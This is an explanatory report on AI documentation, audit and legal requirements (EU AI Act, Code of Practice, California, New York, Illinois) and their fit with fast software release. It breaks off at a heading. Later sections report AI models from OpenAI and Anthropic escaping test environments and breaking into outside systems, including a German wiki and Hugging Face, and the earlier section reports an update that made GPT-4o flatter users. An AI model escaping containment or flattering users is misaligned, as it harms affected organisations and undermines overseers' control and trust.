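# Transparency and audit requirements for deployed AI systems and the speed of commercial development

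## Basic terms of documentation, auditing and software release

Transparency requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are duties to disclose specified information about an AI system to the public, customers or a regulator. Audit requirements oblige a developer to let somebody check the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and report a conclusion. Such duties appear in European and American law, codes of practice and voluntary commitments by AI companies. AI developers have adopted the software industry's established practice of releasing small changes quickly. They release or alter models every few weeks and adjust the products around those models more often.

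Documentation and audit rules are usually written for a fixed, named version of a system that someone can describe, test and sign off, but commercial software keeps changing. How much delay this mismatch causes is an empirical question that depends on what a rule requires and how the software reaches its users.

### How software reaches its users

Companies once planned a program in full, wrote it, tested it and shipped it as a numbered version, a sequence engineers call the waterfall model. Many now practise continuous deployment, which means releasing small changes to users as soon as automated tests pass, often many times a day. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google runs large services, explains that frequent releases each contain few changes, so engineers can undo a faulty change easily and repairs reach users sooner. In Google's experience, new code and new configuration also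 trigger most incidents, so releases need particular care.

Developers usually guard against faulty releases by giving a new version to a few users first. In a canary release, named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas, a small share of traffic goes to the new version while the rest stays on the old one as a control. In Google's example, the new version has a defect that makes 20% of its requests fail. If the canary takes 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1% instead of 20%. When the canary does clearly worse than the control, engineers roll the change back. *Canary Release* explains that the simplest way to do this is to send users back to the old version.

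A staged rollout extends the canary by increasing the share of users who receive a change step by step until everyone has it. An A/B test also gives different users different versions, but for a different purpose. According to *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), a team running a staged rollout monitors continuously for a regression, meaning that something has got worse, while a team running a standard A/B test waits for a fixed period and then judges whether the feature is a success.

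Software that is released quickly is also heavily checked, mostly by machines. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change at the company on its way into production. At each step of a rollout, the system can compare computers that have the change with a matched group that does not, using measures such as crash counts, memory use and error rates. If a check fails, most production pipelines automatically restore the previous version. False alarms still slow releases, because they halt sound changes and lengthen the queue behind them. Meta's engineers took a year to reduce the false alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

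An audit added to this release process has to fit its schedule. Google points out that a team that releases daily cannot run a week-long canary if it tests one change at a time, and a team that releases 20 times a day has far less time still. The automatic checks also depend on signals that a computer can count within minutes or hours, such as error rates, so they would mostly miss a decline in the quality of a chatbot's medical advice.

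AI companies use the same methods with some additions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests each candidate ChatGPT update on prepared questions, has in-house experts try it by hand, and runs safety tests that can block a launch. It then tries the update on a small number of users in an A/B test. An April 2025 update to the model GPT-4o made it flatter its users. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished on Friday. That Sunday night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to soften the effect. The next day, it started a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

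### What can change under the same name

That April update was one of five major updates that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in the model's first year, all under the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by where they occur.

Some changes to a deployed AI system alter the model itself. A developer can train it further, replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it (distillation), or store its weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision to save memory and computing (quantization). Other changes leave the weights alone and alter the system around them: the system prompt, the classifiers that filter questions and answers, the tools the model may use, the sources from which it retrieves text, the amount of computing it may use for an answer, and the rule that decides which of several models replies (routing). A third group affects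 which version a user reaches. The chatbot and the programming interface (API) that business customers use can run different versions under one name, and a provider can swap the model in the middle of a session.

Changes outside a model's weights can matter a good deal to users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints about the company's coding product in spring 2026 to three such changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Another added a line to the system prompt to keep answers short; the company's original tests had shown no harm, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Conversely, one model can have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations with different safeguards.

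Customers who want stability can often request a snapshot, an identifier for one frozen version of a model. Many instead use an alias, a name that the provider points at whatever version it currently recommends. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months, and listed each one in its release notes. Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as an undisclosed change that materially affects a model's behaviour, and they argue that such updates break the link between a published safety test and the product on sale. None of the nine model providers they examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. The obstacle is not purely technical, since the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a fingerprint computed from its content, which lets a tester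 confirm later that nothing has changed.

Outsiders can also look for silent updates statistically. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers over more than four months, and watched for shifts in the probabilities that each model assigned to its next word. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. These changes are unconfirmed. When the researchers asked two providers about earlier shifts, both declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) lists broken functions, altered output formats and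 weakened safety constraints as consequences for businesses that have built products on such endpoints, and proposes that customers run their own tests before they accept an update.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

The documents that AI developers now publish developed from proposals that researchers first circulated in 2018. Electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, but machine learning had nothing comparable. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2021) proposed that dataset creators answer more than fifty questions in seven groups that follow the life of the data: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The creators write down who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented, what errors it contains and which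 tasks it should not be used for.

Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets, because they meant the exercise to make people reflect on what they were building. They accepted that a datasheet "will always take time". They recommend a new datasheet for each version of a dataset that rarely changes. They note that constantly changing datasets are harder to document, but do not offer a solution.

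A model card is a short document that describes a trained model, as a datasheet describes a dataset. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a record of one or two pages with nine sections. The first gives basic details, including the version and how it differs from earlier ones, and the second states which uses are intended and which are out of scope ("not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" is one of the paper's examples). The rest cover the factors that may affect performance (such as users' age or skin type), the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper's main demand is that developers break the results down by group and by combinations of groups, since a good average can hide a high error rate for, say, older women. The card need not reveal proprietary training techniques,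 and a company that cannot describe its training data in full may give a minimal account.

Model cards suited the models of 2018, many of which did one job, such as detecting smiles. A chatbot combines a model with prompts, filters and tools, and its risks depend on all of them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing a broader document, the system card, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system. A system card is now a long report, published with a release, on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards as deployed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, opens with tests under the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

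All three formats are still in use, though not equally. *Blueprints of Trust* notes that model makers still use model cards widely. For flagship releases, the largest developers have moved to system cards, which have grown longer. Abraham and Bucknall put OpenAI's card for GPT-5 at forty pages and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 at more than two hundred. A document's label does not always indicate what it contains. Google, for example, reports safety comparisons between versions in a document that it calls a model card. Not every change gets its own document. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it publishes system cards for big new launches, and after the flattery episode it promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates as well.

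### Disclosure and audit

Readers of even a long system card depend on the company that wrote it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the card, because these relied on in-house test software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. It found similar practices across the industry. Disclosure in general is limited in that readers can compare a developer's statements with other statements but can seldom check them at the source.

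An audit checks a system or its developer against stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or the company's own promises, and reaches a conclusion based on evidence the auditor has examined. This requires auditability, which means that an outsider can check claims about the system and its developer through records, access and staff who answer questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone is not enough to check claims about the most capable systems, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential and because interpreting the details takes expertise. It proposes that, as in financial auditing, a third party review the confidential material and publish only its conclusions.

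Audits differ in who conducts them and how much access the auditor has. The developer's employees carry out an internal audit, and an independent body carries out an external one. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and study the outputs, as any customer can. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, including its weights and the computations that lead to an answer. Internal auditors have usually had more access but less independence than external auditors, though a company can grant outsiders more access under contract. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, and that deeper access comes through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They propose grading audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the audit's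 access and scope support.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, sets out the best-known procedure for an internal audit of an AI system. The procedure draws on practices in aerospace, medicine and finance. It has five stages, all before launch, and each produces documents. The paper applies it to two invented projects: a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

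In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product team's requirements document, confirm which ethical principles the company has committed to, and look for similar products that have caused trouble, but they barely examine the system itself. They then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed and how severely.

In mapping, the auditors examine the people and components involved in a product. They interview engineers and managers, review the history of earlier versions, and produce maps of the people involved and the development process, along with a report on the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists each way a product could fail and the consequences. A false alarm from the abuse-screening tool could separate a family, and a child could die if the tool missed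 a case. The photo booth might not work well for people with autism, who may express emotion differently.

During artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of documents that the product team should already have, including the model card and datasheets. Teams often lack some of these, and the auditors may then require the team to write the missing documents or draft them on the team's behalf. Auditors can make findings from the documents before anyone runs a test. For example, the datasheet for the photo booth's training images showed that 77.8% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or younger.

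In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors attack the system with inputs designed to provoke the failures on their list, and record the results. They combine each failure's likelihood and severity in a chart, grading every risk high, medium or low.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles set at the start of the audit and finish the risk analysis. They work with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. A design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, collects all the documents so that a later reader can reconstruct the key decisions. Management receives a summary report. For the photo booth, the likely outcome is retraining on more varied faces and adding a consent screen. The abuse-screening project might stall or end at this stage.

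Raji and colleagues called the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and considered the slowness a merit, at least where the stakes are high. They allowed for a lighter version and did not say how long the full one takes. They also recognized that the process is hard to combine with fast release. Aerospace and medical-device firms still use methods that produce requirements and records as they go, whereas AI teams work in quick cycles and often leave requirements unwritten. Machine learning adds another problem, which engineers call "Change Anything Change Everything". The parts of a model are so entangled that altering one can change how the others behave, so an auditor who has approved a model cannot safely re-examine only the altered part.

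Parts of the procedure have become routine, notably model cards and adversarial testing, which the industry now calls red teaming. OpenAI's 2025 account of its reviews describes tests and trial use in place of the interviews and the social impact assessment. Developers also now monitor models after release, which the five stages barely cover. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that whenever the deployed model uses tools, the company monitors it for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Brundage and colleagues want audits to continue after release too, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

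### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that want their handling of AI certified commonly use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which means how the organisation manages AI, not a piece of software. The company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. A separate certification firm examines the records, interviews staff and issues the certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks.

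The certificate confirms that these processes exist and operate in a stated part of the business. It does not show that a particular model is accurate, fair or safe, and the standard sets no minimum score for any of these. The certification firm does not rerun the tests reported in a system card, and a certified company must still comply with the law. Because the certificate covers processes rather than individual models, a company can release a new model quickly under the same certificate, provided it follows its own procedures, but customers learn little about that model from the certificate.

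### Five ways a requirement can slow development

Requirements differ in whether they can delay a release. A duty to publish a report within a month after launch takes staff time but does not delay the release. If the same report is a condition of launch, it can stop the release.

A pre-release requirement is one that a developer must meet before releasing a system, or a change to it, to users. Its most visible drawback is delay. Suppose a model is ready on the first of the month and outside evaluators need three weeks to test it, a period called the testing window. If the company has nothing else left to finish, the launch slips by three weeks.

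Documents also go out of date and need revising. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and issued a revised version on 11 June. Among other corrections, the company had to rewrite its description of one safeguard, which now passed certain requests to a different model.

Disclosure can expose secrets. If a company must describe how it selected its training data, a rival may copy the method without paying for the research, and the company then has less reason to invest in further improvements. Audits carry a smaller risk of the same kind, because any outsider with access could leak information.

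Compliance takes staff time and money even when it does not delay a release. An engineer who spends a week answering an auditor's questions loses a week of work on the product, and that week is a larger share of staff time at a start-up with ten employees than at a company with ten thousand.

A requirement can discourage changes that it does not forbid. For example, if any change to a safety filter requires a new review, a team that finds a small improvement may hold it until the next big release, leaving users with the weaker filter for, say, another three months. That release will then contain many changes at once, so if something goes wrong, the engineers will have more trouble finding the cause.

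## What laws and codes require, and by when

Whether a legal duty can delay a release depends on when the developer must meet it, before or after launch, and on which later changes trigger it again. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers many kinds of AI products and adds duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws for companies that train the largest models. None of these laws makes the developer of a general-purpose model wait for government approval. Any delay before launch comes from the developer's own tests and paperwork, and from the outside evaluators it brings in.

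### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, include software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or rates people for credit, and the AI in robot-assisted surgery. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

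Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the contents, including the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the main design choices, datasheets on the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The provider must keep this file for ten years. Under Article 12, the system must log events automatically while it runs, and the provider must keep the logs for at least six months. A team that practises continuous deployment already has some of this material, because its tools record every version and every automated test, but it is less likely to have a written account of its design choices.

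Before launch, the provider also carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for most stand-alone uses, such as hiring software, but an authorised outside body often takes part when the AI is inside a regulated product such as a medical device.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, suppose a company's hiring software learns from new applications every month. The monthly changes do not count as substantial modifications if the company described this learning and its limits in the original file. If the company later sells the same software for deciding promotions, it has changed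 the purpose and must assess the system again.

The definition of a substantial modification is harder to apply when the provider does not control the model inside its product. For example, a company may sell hiring software that uses a chatbot developer's model through an alias, which lets the developer switch the software to a new version without the company's involvement. If the new version ranks some group of applicants lower, the change may be a substantial modification that nobody has assessed. Using a frozen snapshot of the model avoids the problem until the developer retires that snapshot.

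### The 2026 postponement

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for systems inside regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original start dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

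The second recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the main reasons. The technical standards on how providers should comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Together, these delays had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though this was due in August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

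The amendment is weak evidence that documentation slows releases, because the high-risk duties had never applied and nobody could have measured their effect on products. The recital instead describes the burden of uncertainty. When no standard exists, a company has to interpret a general legal requirement by itself, and it may have to redo the work once a standard appears.

The amendment is also meant to relieve some bottlenecks. Bodies that already certify products under other EU laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months without a separate designation under the AI Act. All small and medium-sized enterprises may now use a simpler quality management system, previously open only to the smallest firms. Providers of AI inside regulated products may now test it in real-world conditions before launch.

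Under a transitional rule in Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to keep old designs. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems will also have duties from 2 December 2027. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights before deployment and update that assessment if relevant elements change (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

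### General-purpose models and notices to users

The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers can prepare most of this during training, so it should seldom delay a launch.

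Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure the models against theft.

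The number of models above this threshold is growing. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* carries a statement from the experts who drafted the related code of practice with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. If the threshold stays the same, duties designed for a few flagship models could apply to much more ordinary ones.

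Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and companies that publish deepfakes to label them. Generated text, images, audio and video must also carry marks that software can detect. 高 reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, while newer systems must have them from launch. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A team can build the notice and the marking into a product once and keep them in later releases, but a new kind of output, such as a synthetic voice, takes more work before launch.

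### The Code of Practice at launch

Article 55 leaves most of the details open. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, supplies them for companies that choose to sign it. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance, but companies that don't sign still have to satisfy Article 55 in some other way.

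A signatory must approve a safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the framework within five business days of approval. It then carries out a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one with tests and threat scenarios, and decides whether the risks are acceptable by the criteria in its framework. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company may launch the model only once it has judged the risks acceptable, but it does not need an official to agree with that judgment.

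The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Testers need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods, so a company can justify a shorter period. Outside evaluators have often had less time than that. The requirement for enough time covers both the company's own staff and the independent outside evaluators it must normally bring in. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found none who were qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

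The results go into a Model Report, the risk assessment that signatories give the AI Office for each model. The report must contain:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the system prompt and a description of each version on offer;
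- a description of the safeguards and their limits;
- any available reports by outside evaluators;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office must have access to this report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report at once. The interim report must still contain the argument that the risks are acceptable and any news that changes the wider risk picture. The extra time is only for writing the report, so the company must still finish the tests and make the decision before launch.

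Suppose a model is ready for its final tests on Monday 7 June 2027 and the company allows 20 business days for them. The tests end on Friday 2 July, and the company could launch on Monday 5 July, with the full report due by 26 July. Testing could therefore delay the launch by four weeks. The company can shorten the delay by testing earlier versions during training, since the Code lets it reuse results that are still valid. It can also release the model in other countries first, because the deadline depends on release in the EU market.

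### Changes after launch

Measure 7.6, on updates to the Model Report, is the most important provision for software that changes often. A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument that the risks are acceptable. Possible causes include further training, access to additional tools, more computing per answer, new kinds of use, a serious incident, and the discovery that the original tests were unsound. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must complete a full reassessment and update the report before it releases the change. For other causes, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

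Whether a change requires reassessment depends on the word "materially". The great majority of changes in a continuous deployment process, such as a new button, a faster server or a friendlier tone, need no reassessment because they do not affect whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But a company that gives its model the ability to run code on other people's computers may have to stop and repeat the cyberattack tests. The company first decides for itself whether a change is material, and the AI Office can question that decision later.

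Small changes could add up without any one of them reaching this threshold, so the Code requires an updated report at least every six months for each company's most capable models on the market. A company is exempt if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk. Because of the second exemption, a fast developer that keeps replacing its best model may seldom have to provide a six-monthly update, though it will still have to report on each new model.

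The "similarly safe or safer" rule matters most for smaller and cheaper models. A company compares the new model with a "safe reference model", normally an earlier one that went through the full assessment. The new model qualifies for a given risk if:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause that harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
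- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company can then skip the independent evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies, the company also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report, but it still has to send the report itself, including the comparison. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

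This is a sensible way to spare low-risk releases, but it depends on good benchmarks. A test that the reference model has already almost solved cannot show that a new model is more capable. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover such measurement errors but does not specify its size.

### Incident deadlines

Incident reporting begins when something goes wrong, so it cannot delay a launch directly. The time allowed depends on the harm, and runs from the day on which the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

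| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. To explain what happened, it needs to know which version was running, with which prompt and safeguards. A company that changes its product every day needs good records to provide those details within two days.

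Some misbehaviour fits none of the four categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki without stealing anything or causing measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report, although the Code set no obvious deadline for one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

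The AI Office acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the supervisors very cooperative until then. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office assumes companies have used the year of grace to prepare their documents. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

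Two days later the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers of the most advanced models prevent people or AI systems from stealing them, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published their training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

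The Commission asked further questions after two incidents during the summer, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Uuk reports that the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

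Both investigations would test how far the Act applies to a company's internal research. The Act exempts research, and the duties in Article 55 begin when a model goes on the market. OpenAI has attributed the attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face mainly to a research model that it never released. The opposing argument, according to Stanciuc, is that the incidents may show that risk assessment failed during internal research. If the Commission prevails, developers may have to document and secure their internal tests more thoroughly before they have anything to release.

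People also disagree about how well reporting worked. Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. Uuk summarises an open letter with a broader criticism, that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

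An information request does not suspend sales of a model. Enforcement has so far taken up companies' staff time and may lead to fines, but the Commission has not announced any order to withdraw a model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles the European rules but requires much less before launch. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with combined annual revenue, including affiliates, above $500 million.

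SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card that contains the same information satisfies the law, so companies that already publish system cards have little new to write.

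SB 53 sets no minimum testing time and does not require outside evaluators. But it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a company's own promises legally binding. A company that promises four weeks of testing in its framework can break the law by stopping after two. The 2026 complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is based on this duty to follow the framework. Large developers must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

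SB 53 also requires the transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model, but does not define the phrase. The EU definition concerns high-risk systems and offers little help. A developer that releases several versions a month must decide for itself which qualify, and the state's attorney general may later disagree. Since the report is short, a cautious company can publish one whenever it is in doubt.

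Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

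New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Both apply to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and require them to publish a safety framework. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter, at 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must register with the state, which had opened registration by November 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act*, an article in the trade publication The Paypers.

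Neither law requires an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, does. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Because the audits are annual and not tied to releases, a company need not delay a model to wait for one. By the time the auditor reports, though, the company may have replaced most of the models it was selling at the start of the year.

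### Federal law and preemption

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The bill would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day.

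Developers have also watched for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses in January 2027. For now, developers have to plan for the state laws as written.

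### Four changes under each regime

A hypothetical developer illustrates the differences. It has annual revenue above $500 million, has signed the Code of Practice, and sells its models in the EU and all three states. Its current flagship has a complete Model Report. In one quarter of 2027, it edits the system prompt, releases a cheaper small model, gives the flagship new tools and launches a new flagship. The table compares the Code with California's law, which New York's broadly follows.

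| Change | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine system-prompt edit | Nothing before release; new prompt goes into the next Model Report update | No report |
| Cheaper small model | Before release: risk identification, light benchmarks and comparison with a reference model. By launch: Model Report | Transparency report by launch, if training exceeded 10^26 operations |
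| New tool access | Before release: full reassessment and updated report, if the tools materially undermine the safety argument | Transparency report by launch, if the result is a "substantially modified" model |
| New flagship | Before release: full assessment, normally with outside evaluators. By launch: Model Report, or an interim report with up to 15 business days for the rest | Transparency report by launch |

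Under every regime, a company can release a prompt edit that shortens answers the same day. If its safety argument relied on an instruction to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, the Code requires a full reassessment before it releases an edit removing that instruction. In California, that edit is unlikely to count as a substantial modification because it doesn't change the trained model, but the company would break the law if its own framework promised a review of such changes and it skipped the review.

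The small model may fall outside the strictest rules. If its training used less than 10^25 operations, Article 55 would usually not apply, and the company would have to provide only the basic documentation and the training-data summary. Above that level, the comparison with the old flagship should be quick, as long as the small model is weaker on every relevant test. California's SB 53 threshold includes the computing that went into an earlier model when a developer modifies that model, but the law does not specify how to treat a new small model trained on a larger model's answers.

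New tools are the hardest case. A calculator changes little, but a tool that lets the model operate a web browser could make it much better at cyberattacks. The Code lists access to additional tools as a possible reason for reassessment, and four weeks of tests would be a long delay for a feature that took engineers one week to build. The company can avoid much of that delay by planning ahead, because the Code already requires evaluators to test a model with the tools that the developer plans or is considering for it. If the original assessment covered the browser tool, releasing the tool later in the quarter may not undermine that assessment. In California, the company has to guess whether a flagship with a browser is a substantially modified model, but a wrong guess would lead only to a short report and possibly a fine, with no testing period.

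The company must finish testing the new flagship before launching it in the EU, and the tests could take the four weeks shown in the calendar above. Under California and New York law, it could launch as soon as it had tested the model as it committed to do in its own framework and published the result. Illinois adds no requirements before launch, since its first audits begin in 2028.

Of the four changes, only the flagship is certain to need a long assessment before release, and only in the EU. The tool access might need one too. A developer that releases a flagship twice a year would need two of these assessments a year, while one that releases a more capable model every six weeks would spend most of its time in four-week testing periods unless it tested during training.

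## Economic models of disclosure, delay and competition

### Delay and the number of releases

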